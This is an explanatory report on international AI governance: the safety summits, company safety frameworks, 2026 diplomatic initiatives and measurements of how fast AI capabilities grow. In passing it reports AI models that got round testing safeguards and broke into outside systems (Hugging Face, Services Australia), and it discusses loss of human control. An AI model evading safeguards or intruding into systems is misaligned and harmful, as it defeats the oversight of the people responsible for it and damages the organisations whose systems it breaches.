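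The United States did not sign the Paris statement. Vice President J.D. Vance complained at the summit of "hand-wringing about safety", and his speech sought to turn the discussion towards opportunity, as White House science adviser Kratsios (2026) recalled in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. Britain, which had started the series, also declined to sign, saying that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

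The most practical result was a voluntary reporting framework for AI developers, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched at the Paris summit. Companies can use it to disclose how they follow the voluntary code of conduct that the G7 agreed in 2023 for companies that build advanced AI. A second version of the framework was in preparation by March 2026, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026).

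### New Delhi, February 2026

India widened the agenda to include economic development, access to computing power and the use of AI in public services. It also opened the event to about 300,000 people, whereas Bletchley was a closed meeting.

The United States and China both endorsed the declaration, which consists of voluntary initiatives. On security, it recognises the value of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools, benchmarks and good practices. It contains no promise about dangerous capabilities.

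Kratsios told the summit that the US government would "totally reject global governance of AI". The US decision to sign the declaration did not contradict this position, because the declaration created no body with power over any country. Brookings thinks the signature suggests that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules.

*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that companies pledged to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in languages and cultures that developers often neglect. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon among the participants, along with Indian companies such as Sarvam AI. The second pledge could help safety if the testing exposed safeguards that fail in less common languages, but neither pledge commits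 a company to hold back a dangerous model.

Published counts of the declaration's signatories range from 86 to 91, mainly because more countries joined and some reports left out international organisations:

- On 21 February, 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it, as reported in The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026). Many outlets combined them into a total of 88.
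- Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).
- The list in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has 89 names because it includes Bangladesh but not the other two late arrivals.
- Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed* (2026) counts 89 countries and the EU, which leaves out the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

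The full total is therefore 89 countries and two organisations.

| Summit | Who signed | Notable refusals | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU (New Zealand joined later) | – | UK government |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU; ministers: 27 countries and the EU | China | Australian government, *From Turing to Tomorrow* |
| Paris, February 2025 | 61 signatories | United States, Britain | The Week, Brookings |
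| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 countries and two organisations | – | IANS, Embassy of India, Belgrade |

### What companies promised in Seoul

The most specific promises from any of the summits came from companies. Sixteen of them agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day in Seoul, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company undertook to:

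1. assess the risks of its frontier models before releasing them and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards;
3. explain how its safeguards would keep risks below those thresholds;
4. not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards could do so;
5. publish a safety framework covering these points before the Paris summit.

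The fourth promise is stricter than anything in California's SB 53, but each company sets its own threshold, as it does under the EU's Code of Practice.

The companies also promised to give trusted bodies details that could not be made public. The commitments specifically mention "home governments", meaning the government of the country where a company is headquartered, which for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is the United States. A company could therefore keep this promise and still tell Britain or Australia very little.

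### Who published a framework

The Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. By then, six companies had fully met their commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to a civil-society tracker cited in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that four more companies joined the Seoul commitments after the summit, bringing the total to 20. In an early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of the companies' frameworks, xAI had only a draft and Nvidia had nothing. The later version lists published frameworks for both, bringing the number of companies that have published one to 12 of the 20.

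METR lists six companies without a safety framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but neither document met the promise to address severe risks. All three Chinese signatories were among the companies without a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

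Some of the eight companies matter more than others. The Chinese developers were closer to the frontier than Inflection AI and IBM, which were not competing to build the most capable model. Mistral has since signed the EU's Code of Practice and must give the AI Office a safety framework, whether or not it publishes one.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had these frameworks before the Seoul summit. The summit spread the practice to companies such as Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and gave outsiders a list of promises to judge the companies by.

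### How strong the frameworks are

The nonprofit SaferAI scored all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from nuclear power, aviation and finance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports a median score of 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

Low marks are not surprising when the standard comes from industries with decades of experience, so comparing the AI companies with each other is more informative. The researchers combined the best mark any company had earned on each criterion, which gave 54%. Suppose one company scores 60% on outside audits and nothing on staff training, while another does the reverse. If the two criteria count equally, each averages 30%, but a company that copied the better practice in both areas would score 60%. Most developers could therefore improve a good deal by adopting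 what a competitor already does.

The thresholds are especially weak. Under the Seoul commitments, the company or outsiders should be able to assess whether a model has crossed one. Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and that many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable test. Most also kept wide discretion over important steps such as pausing development. Some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why, although they had promised in Seoul to give reasons for changes.

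These scores measure what companies have written, and a company might do more or less in practice. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) found that outsiders often could not tell whether companies followed their frameworks. At that time, only Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should make such reviews routine for large developers.

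California and the EU have since based legal duties on the kind of safety framework that companies agreed to publish in Seoul, which is probably the most important effect of the Seoul commitments.

### The International AI Safety Report

The participants at Bletchley wanted a shared account of the evidence. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the resulting International AI Safety Report. More than 100 experts contribute, and governments nominate people to an advisory panel, but the writers decide what goes into the report. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, the first full edition before Paris and the second before New Delhi.

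On risk management, the 2026 edition discusses model evaluations, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments. In an if-then commitment, a developer decides in advance what it will do if a model reaches a certain capability. For example, it might promise that if a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, it will not release the model until testers have failed to get past the model's safeguards. Brookings found the report concrete about testing and safeguards, and open about immature benchmarks and gaps in the evidence.

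Bengio and colleagues also note that most risk management by developers is still voluntary. The report's main drawback is that the 2026 edition came out in February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and several months before the Hugging Face attack. A minister who relied on it alone would have missed the year's most important evidence.

### The network of government institutes

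In Seoul, leaders from ten countries and the EU also agreed to build a network of publicly backed institutes. They wanted the institutes to share information about models and incidents, create tests together and make their methods compatible. The network began work in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American institute had already dropped "safety" from its own name, but it has remained involved in the network, according to Brookings.

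American, British and Singaporean experts led the network's first joint test, which used Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1. They examined the model's general knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent facts. In 2025 the institutes moved on to AI agents, testing for fraud, cyber capabilities and leaks of sensitive information.

These exercises focused mainly on testing methods, since differences in method can change a model's score. They helped the institutes find such differences but did not set a common pass mark or determine whether any model was safe to release.

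The network also gives its members no right to see a model, as the US restrictions on Mythos made plain.

### From safety to investment

Critics say the summits began as talks about catastrophic risk and turned into a trade fair. The summit texts support much of this charge. The Bletchley signatories wrote of catastrophic harm and "unintended issues of control", and the Seoul ministers described deception and self-replication. The New Delhi declaration doesn't contain the words "risk", "safety" or "frontier".

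The summits turned towards commerce more gradually than the critics sometimes suggest. The Bletchley declaration opened with AI's opportunities, and the leaders in Seoul gave innovation and inclusivity as much prominence as safety. Some policymakers quoted by Nolan date the turn to Paris. The New Delhi text is more about access and development than investment, though at the event around it an Indian minister said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology in India over the next two years.

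Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said participants in New Delhi discussed dangers such as loss of control "with greater urgency than ever" in the corridors. The summit's official outcome did not reflect those discussions. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about AI risk, was more positive and hoped the company pledges would lead to binding agreements.

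Kratsios defended the change of direction and thought it had not gone far enough. He argued that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. The second point is a serious one, because a country with little access to AI has reasons to care about more than frontier safety. But within five months, at least some of the risks were no longer speculative. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and his own government had set up a system for testing powerful models before release.

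Supporters of the wider agenda can point to participation, which rose from 28 countries at Bletchley to 89 in New Delhi. The New Delhi summit was also open to more people, but attendees told NBC News that fewer of the government and business leaders who make policy came (*India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, 2026). A larger group is useful if its members later agree to share incident reports or recognise one another's tests.

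But governments probably didn't have to drop warnings about catastrophic risk to bring in more countries. India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had all accepted them at Bletchley. The change in American policy between 2023 and 2026 probably mattered at least as much as the effort to include more countries, since it would have made the same warnings harder for the United States to sign.

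The argument that the summits created lasting institutions is stronger, but it mostly supports the first two. The safety report, the institutes' network and the company commitments all came from Bletchley and Seoul and continued after the summits' theme changed.

### Plans for Geneva

Switzerland will host the fifth summit at Geneva's Palexpo centre on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for everyone, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, will help shape the programme. Governments, companies, researchers and civil-society groups can take part in preparatory events.

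The main event of the 2027 Geneva summit will cost about 6 million Swiss francs, and sponsors will have no influence over the agenda or political outcomes, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). It will run back to back with AI for Good, a yearly UN technology conference. Switzerland wants to establish "stable and effective processes" for international dialogue, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). Such processes would address a weakness of the summits, since each new host has been able to change their focus.

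The summits are also getting further apart. Six months passed between Bletchley and Seoul, nine between Seoul and Paris, and twelve between Paris and New Delhi. The Geneva summit will come sixteen months after New Delhi. The United Arab Emirates will host the one after Geneva in 2028, according to Swissinfo.

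## Attempts in 2026 to agree international rules

With the next AI summit not due until June 2027, governments sought agreement from June 2026 onwards through the G7, the United Nations, the G20, smaller coalitions and direct talks between the United States and China. By early December they had produced several texts and two target dates, but no rule on advanced AI that a government or company has to follow.

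### What an international agreement would need

When Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, proposed an international institution for AI in September, he compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Nuclear control has four things that a declaration usually lacks:

- a defined threshold, so that everyone knows what the rules cover;
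- inspection or some other way to verify that countries follow them;
- a body that judges whether someone has broken them;
- consequences for a breach.

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. IAEA inspectors check their nuclear material, the agency's board decides whether a state has broken its obligations, and the UN Security Council can impose sanctions. North Korea built a bomb anyway, so even a system with commitments, inspections, rulings and sanctions can fail.

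A threshold would be harder to define for AI. Suppose governments agreed to require special safeguards for any model that can complete cyber tasks lasting eight hours. AISI found that leading models could handle tasks of about 2 hours on a small computing budget and about 14 hours on a larger one. The same model would fall below or above the threshold depending on the budget, so the agreement would have to specify how models are tested as well as the number of hours.

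Verification is harder too, because a model is a file that its owner can copy and hide. The data centres used to train frontier models are much easier to find, and inspectors might start there. But counting chips doesn't show what a company is using them for.

### The G7 at Evian

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, just after the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They promised closer coordination on advanced AI and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess its effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

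They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reported that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told leaders and technology executives that sharing was in the "mutual interest" of both sides. The Europeans were asking for access at least as much as for common rules.

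The United States belongs to the G7 and could have granted that access. But in September it asked for new models to be kept from AISI, so a partnership without written rights looks worth little to countries with less to offer than Britain.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

In 2024, an advisory group set up by UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, as he recalled in the United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*. The General Assembly established both in August 2025, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026).

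The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI tells governments what researchers do and don't know about the technology. Its preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, found rapid progress in reasoning, coding and science, and listed cyberattacks and hard-to-control "superintelligence" among the risks. A separate brief in September covered loss of human control.

The panel does much the same job as the International AI Safety Report, but with a mandate from the General Assembly. It depends on others for its evidence and, unlike the IAEA, which can send inspectors to sites, it relies on companies choosing to share what they know. When the September brief came out, Guterres encouraged experts from frontier developers and safety institutes to work with the panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

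The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly forum where governments and others can coordinate their approaches. States could eventually negotiate rules there, but its task so far is discussion.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control at UN headquarters on 21 September. It had 22 signatories from 20 countries, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The 22 include von der Leyen and both Finland's president and its prime minister. Among the other countries were Germany, Spain, Australia, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa.

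The full text, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), refers to AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards and entered real-world systems. The leaders make three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give evaluators enough access.
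2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and help every region obtain expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The third request contains the outline of a real agreement, but the leaders did not define the thresholds, explain how verification would work or set a date. Convening states would not by itself stop a release.

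The first request has a different problem, which is that the signatories did not promise to pass the laws needed to make testing mandatory. Companies can adopt a test voluntarily, but only governments can require one. The EU already requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them, so the Commission's president was asking others to do the same. Most of the other signatories have yet to adopt the policy the Call describes.

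The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories (Hindustan Times, 2026). Guterres welcomed the Call and urged UN members to explore the proposed institution.

### Talks between the United States and China

The two governments had already agreed on one narrow point in November 2024, when President Biden and President Xi Jinping said that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had not taken that position before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

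Presidents Trump and Xi held a summit in Washington in September 2026. They set up a dialogue on what the White House now calls "super intelligence", with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a communication channel for incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides were discussing AI agents that act outside their controls and cyberattacks by non-state groups.

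The incident channel could be useful because neither country has to admit an inspector. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company, for example, the US government could quickly tell China that it had not ordered an attack.

The channel will work only if someone responds to the messages sent through it. The White House document does not specify which agencies will run the channel or which incidents will trigger its use, according to Arab 48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). OpenAI's email about the Australian breach was handled slowly, and the same could happen to messages sent through this channel.

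Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump told reporters that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

Bessent was more specific, saying the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That would extend the 2024 principle well beyond nuclear weapons.

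Compliance would also be very hard to check. Bessent did not explain what counts as "major", and an officer who approves a machine's plan in two seconds is arguably "involved". Each country would need to see inside its rival's military command to find out how such decisions are really made there, and neither is likely to allow that.

### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers on 9 November, many of them by video. The result was a joint declaration, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) gives the full list of signatories:

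- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.
- **Civil society:** LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri.

According to ABC Color, developers promised to inform the public about their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, help qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and build ways to shut them down. Governments promised to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

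The signatories will also work on a common framework for evaluating models, drawing on the existing network of government institutes. They plan to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. This is the most useful promise in the Call because outsiders currently struggle to compare one institute's tests with another's, though its value will depend on who decides which results are sensitive.

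The French presidency gave no timetable or sanctions, according to *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026). The French group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call had no means of enforcement (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, objected to nothing in the declaration, but told Global News that it would fail without regulators to follow it up, because voluntary standards had failed before (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*).

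The French presidency somewhat overstated the Call's novelty by presenting it as the first to bring together company commitments for a coordinated international response. Companies had already made joint commitments in Seoul, including a promise to hold back dangerous models, which goes further than building a way to shut them down.

### Two target dates in November 2027

On 23 November, at a conference in Barbados, Guterres asked UN members to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", backed by "independent and credible oversight" (Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He suggested starting with common safety standards, a system for evaluating risks and minimum requirements for independent oversight (Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*).

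A secretary-general can set a deadline but can't make governments meet it, and Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026. An earlier deadline, for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI, is about to pass. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff at leading AI companies, called for that agreement by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025).

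Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, made his own proposal on 30 November. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four principles:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
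- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham based his warning on a letter from AISI. The institute wrote that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though this was highly uncertain, and that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Manchester summit takes place on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

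The G20 has a big advantage over the coalitions behind the Call for Control and the Paris Call because the United States and China are both members. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) describes an analysis of 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 that found consistently cooperative language on AI and no talk of a race. Turobov takes this as proof that cooperation can survive wars and trade disputes. The G20's record is less encouraging than that suggests, because the AI principles it adopted in 2019 were non-binding, and governments find it easier to keep agreeing when the agreement doesn't require them to do anything.

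### Who signed and who stayed away

The table compares the two declarations that governments could sign, as they stood at launch. It has no company entries for the Call for Control because only leaders signed it.

| | Call for Control | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Main content | Requests for testing, shared incident reports and an international institution | Promises of independent evaluation, public risk information and shutdown mechanisms |
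| United States | No | Attended, did not sign |
| China | No | No |
| Britain, Japan | No | Attended, did not sign |
| France | No | Yes |
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway | Yes | Yes |
| Germany, Australia, Singapore, South Africa | Yes | No |
| European Commission | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI | – | Yes |
| Google, Meta, xAI | – | No |

The Paris Call added only one government, France, to those that had already backed the Call for Control. No EU representative was on the list of participants, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Some reports counted Japan as a supporter, but it is not on the official list. Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could take different approaches to overseeing models.

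The absence of the United States and China is especially important because most of the leading AI developers are based there. The United States has OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and China has DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Only their governments can readily inspect these companies or stop them from training a model. Other countries can set conditions for access to their markets, as the EU does, but that gives them little control over a model its developer uses only in its home country.

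American companies can sign without their government, but their promises are then less reliable. OpenAI and Anthropic promised in Paris to help independent experts evaluate their models. If the US government tells them to keep a model from foreign testers, as it did in September, they will probably comply.

### Why Washington objects and what Beijing wants

The United States had already rejected global governance of AI at the New Delhi summit in February. Trump's main reason is competition with China, which is also his main reason for regulating AI lightly at home. After the September summit, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and was at least a year ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

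Bessent also gave a security reason, calling the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Trump has dismissed the need for any outside control. In a September post quoted in the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

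The competition argument is strong as long as nobody can check what the other side is doing. A country that trusted a promise and slowed down could lose its lead to one that secretly carried on. But this is also the best reason to work on verification, which could make a limit safe to accept. An American lead also does not protect anyone from American models, which were responsible for the break-ins at Hugging Face and Services Australia.

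China supports international cooperation in principle. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that Xi spoke at the White House of a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control". In Shenzhen, he called for China and the United States to coordinate against safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

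China gives up little by taking that position as long as there is no agreed test for human control. The position also suits China because it is behind, and could catch up more easily if the leading developers slowed down. China also wants access to American chips, and Xi criticised US export controls at his 2024 meeting with Biden. Three days before the Shenzhen talks, the US tightened its restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, and China objected.

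Cui Fan, an economist at a Beijing university, thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). An incident hotline is compatible with both aims, but they are harder to combine in inspections, which could expose American trade secrets to China. Inspections would also require much more openness from Chinese developers, who publish few safety results.

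### How the initiatives compare

The next table shows how far each initiative meets the conditions for an agreement. It leaves out the G7 meeting, which mainly commissioned studies, and has no column for consequences because none of the initiatives has set a penalty.

| Initiative | Target date | Threshold | Who would check | Who would judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | None | None | Panel reviews evidence | Nobody |
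| Call for Control | None | Mentioned but undefined | Possible new institution | Undecided |
| US-China talks | None for the guardrails | "Major" military operations, undefined | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Paris Call | None | None yet | Independent evaluators | Nobody named |
| Guterres's framework | November 2027 | None yet | Independent oversight, undefined | Undecided |
| Manchester Compact | 27–28 November 2027 | None yet | Independent experts | Undecided |

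AISI could begin to fill one of these gaps. It is due to publish details of new international standards before Trump hosts the G20 leaders in Miami in December. If the standards include specific tests and pass marks, governments will have a threshold to negotiate over. They would still have to decide who may test American or Chinese models, and what happens when a model fails.

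## How fast AI develops and how fast governments act

The UN secretary-general and Britain's prime minister are both aiming for international agreements on AI by November 2027. If recent trends continue, leading models will by then complete tasks roughly three to eight times as long as they can now. That estimate is based on tests of the longest tasks models can complete and on how many months that length takes to double. Governments' timetables are also in months, so readers can estimate how far models will advance before a law takes effect.

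### How testers measure the length of a task

The length of a task means the time a skilled person would need for it. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on the tasks it gives to models. The suite has more than a hundred tasks, and a model attempts each one six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. One way to write such a curve is:

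P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here P is the model's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. METR calls h the 50% time horizon.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, and b is 1. Its chance of completing a 3-hour task is 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 80%. Its 80% horizon is therefore 3 hours, so two accurate headlines could report horizons for the same model that differ by a factor of four.

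A model with a two-hour horizon can succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Doubling times

Between 2019 and early 2025, the length of the software tasks that the best models could complete doubled about every seven months. It has grown faster since late 2024, when developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. The table gives the main estimates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports the two from Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm that tested ten security professionals for comparison.

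| Kind of task | Period or date of estimate | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | METR |
| Software | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months (4 with Mythos Preview) | AISI, from METR's data |
| Cyber | Estimated November 2025 | 8 months | AISI |
| Cyber | Since late 2024, estimated February 2026 | 4.7 months | AISI |
| Cyber | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | The Decoder |
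| Cyber | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | The Decoder |

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either of AISI's cyber trends predicted. In May, AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Its 4.7-month estimate had stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when it left out any one earlier model.

The figures for individual models are much less certain than the trend. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. But as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The low end would mean no progress since GPT-5.2, and the high end would mean more than three doublings in two months. The interval is wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left too few failures to estimate the limit of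 its ability. METR now warns that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable.

In late 2023, the best AI models completed fewer than 5% of AISI's software tasks that would take an expert at least an hour. By mid-2025, the best models completed more than 40%.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about how well AI does real work, because a computer can score every task, no other people are involved, and mistakes rarely have consequences. He also thinks the people METR timed were too few and too similar to its own staff. METR accepts much of the criticism about realism and has itself found that models do worse on messier tasks.

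These objections weaken claims about what a model with a 12-hour horizon could do in an office, but they affect the estimated doubling time less. If METR's professionals took twice as long as an experienced insider on every task, correcting for this would halve every horizon, but horizons would still double about every four months. The trend would be wrong only if the proportional error changed as tasks got longer or models got newer.

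### Acceleration inside Anthropic

Public tests can miss progress that a company has not yet released. Anthropic let METR look at internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

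The main evidence that AI progress has sped up is Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

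METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the current acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treats those answers as very weak evidence because they came from informal polls and because one person's faster coding does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

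Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying they avoid giving other developers a "roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That concern is reasonable, but without the evidence, a government planning around the doubled pace has to trust METR's judgement.

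Public releases give a weaker signal that AI development is accelerating. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. A government that relied on public releases could therefore have missed the acceleration.

### What OpenAI's agents can do

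In OpenAI researchers' real work, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that AI agents completed unaided rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

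Part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over to AI. People also supplied most of the main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models. In September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report in the same series, that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and hoped to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI's overall speed-up looks smaller than Anthropic's. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for leading models since late 2024. That is about 17% faster, though the two figures cover different periods and models.

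In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that forecasters have misread the benchmarks. From June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. The agents' 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks also suggests that they have even odds of completing a task of somewhat under three hours, far below the 12 hours METR estimated for Opus 4.6 in February.

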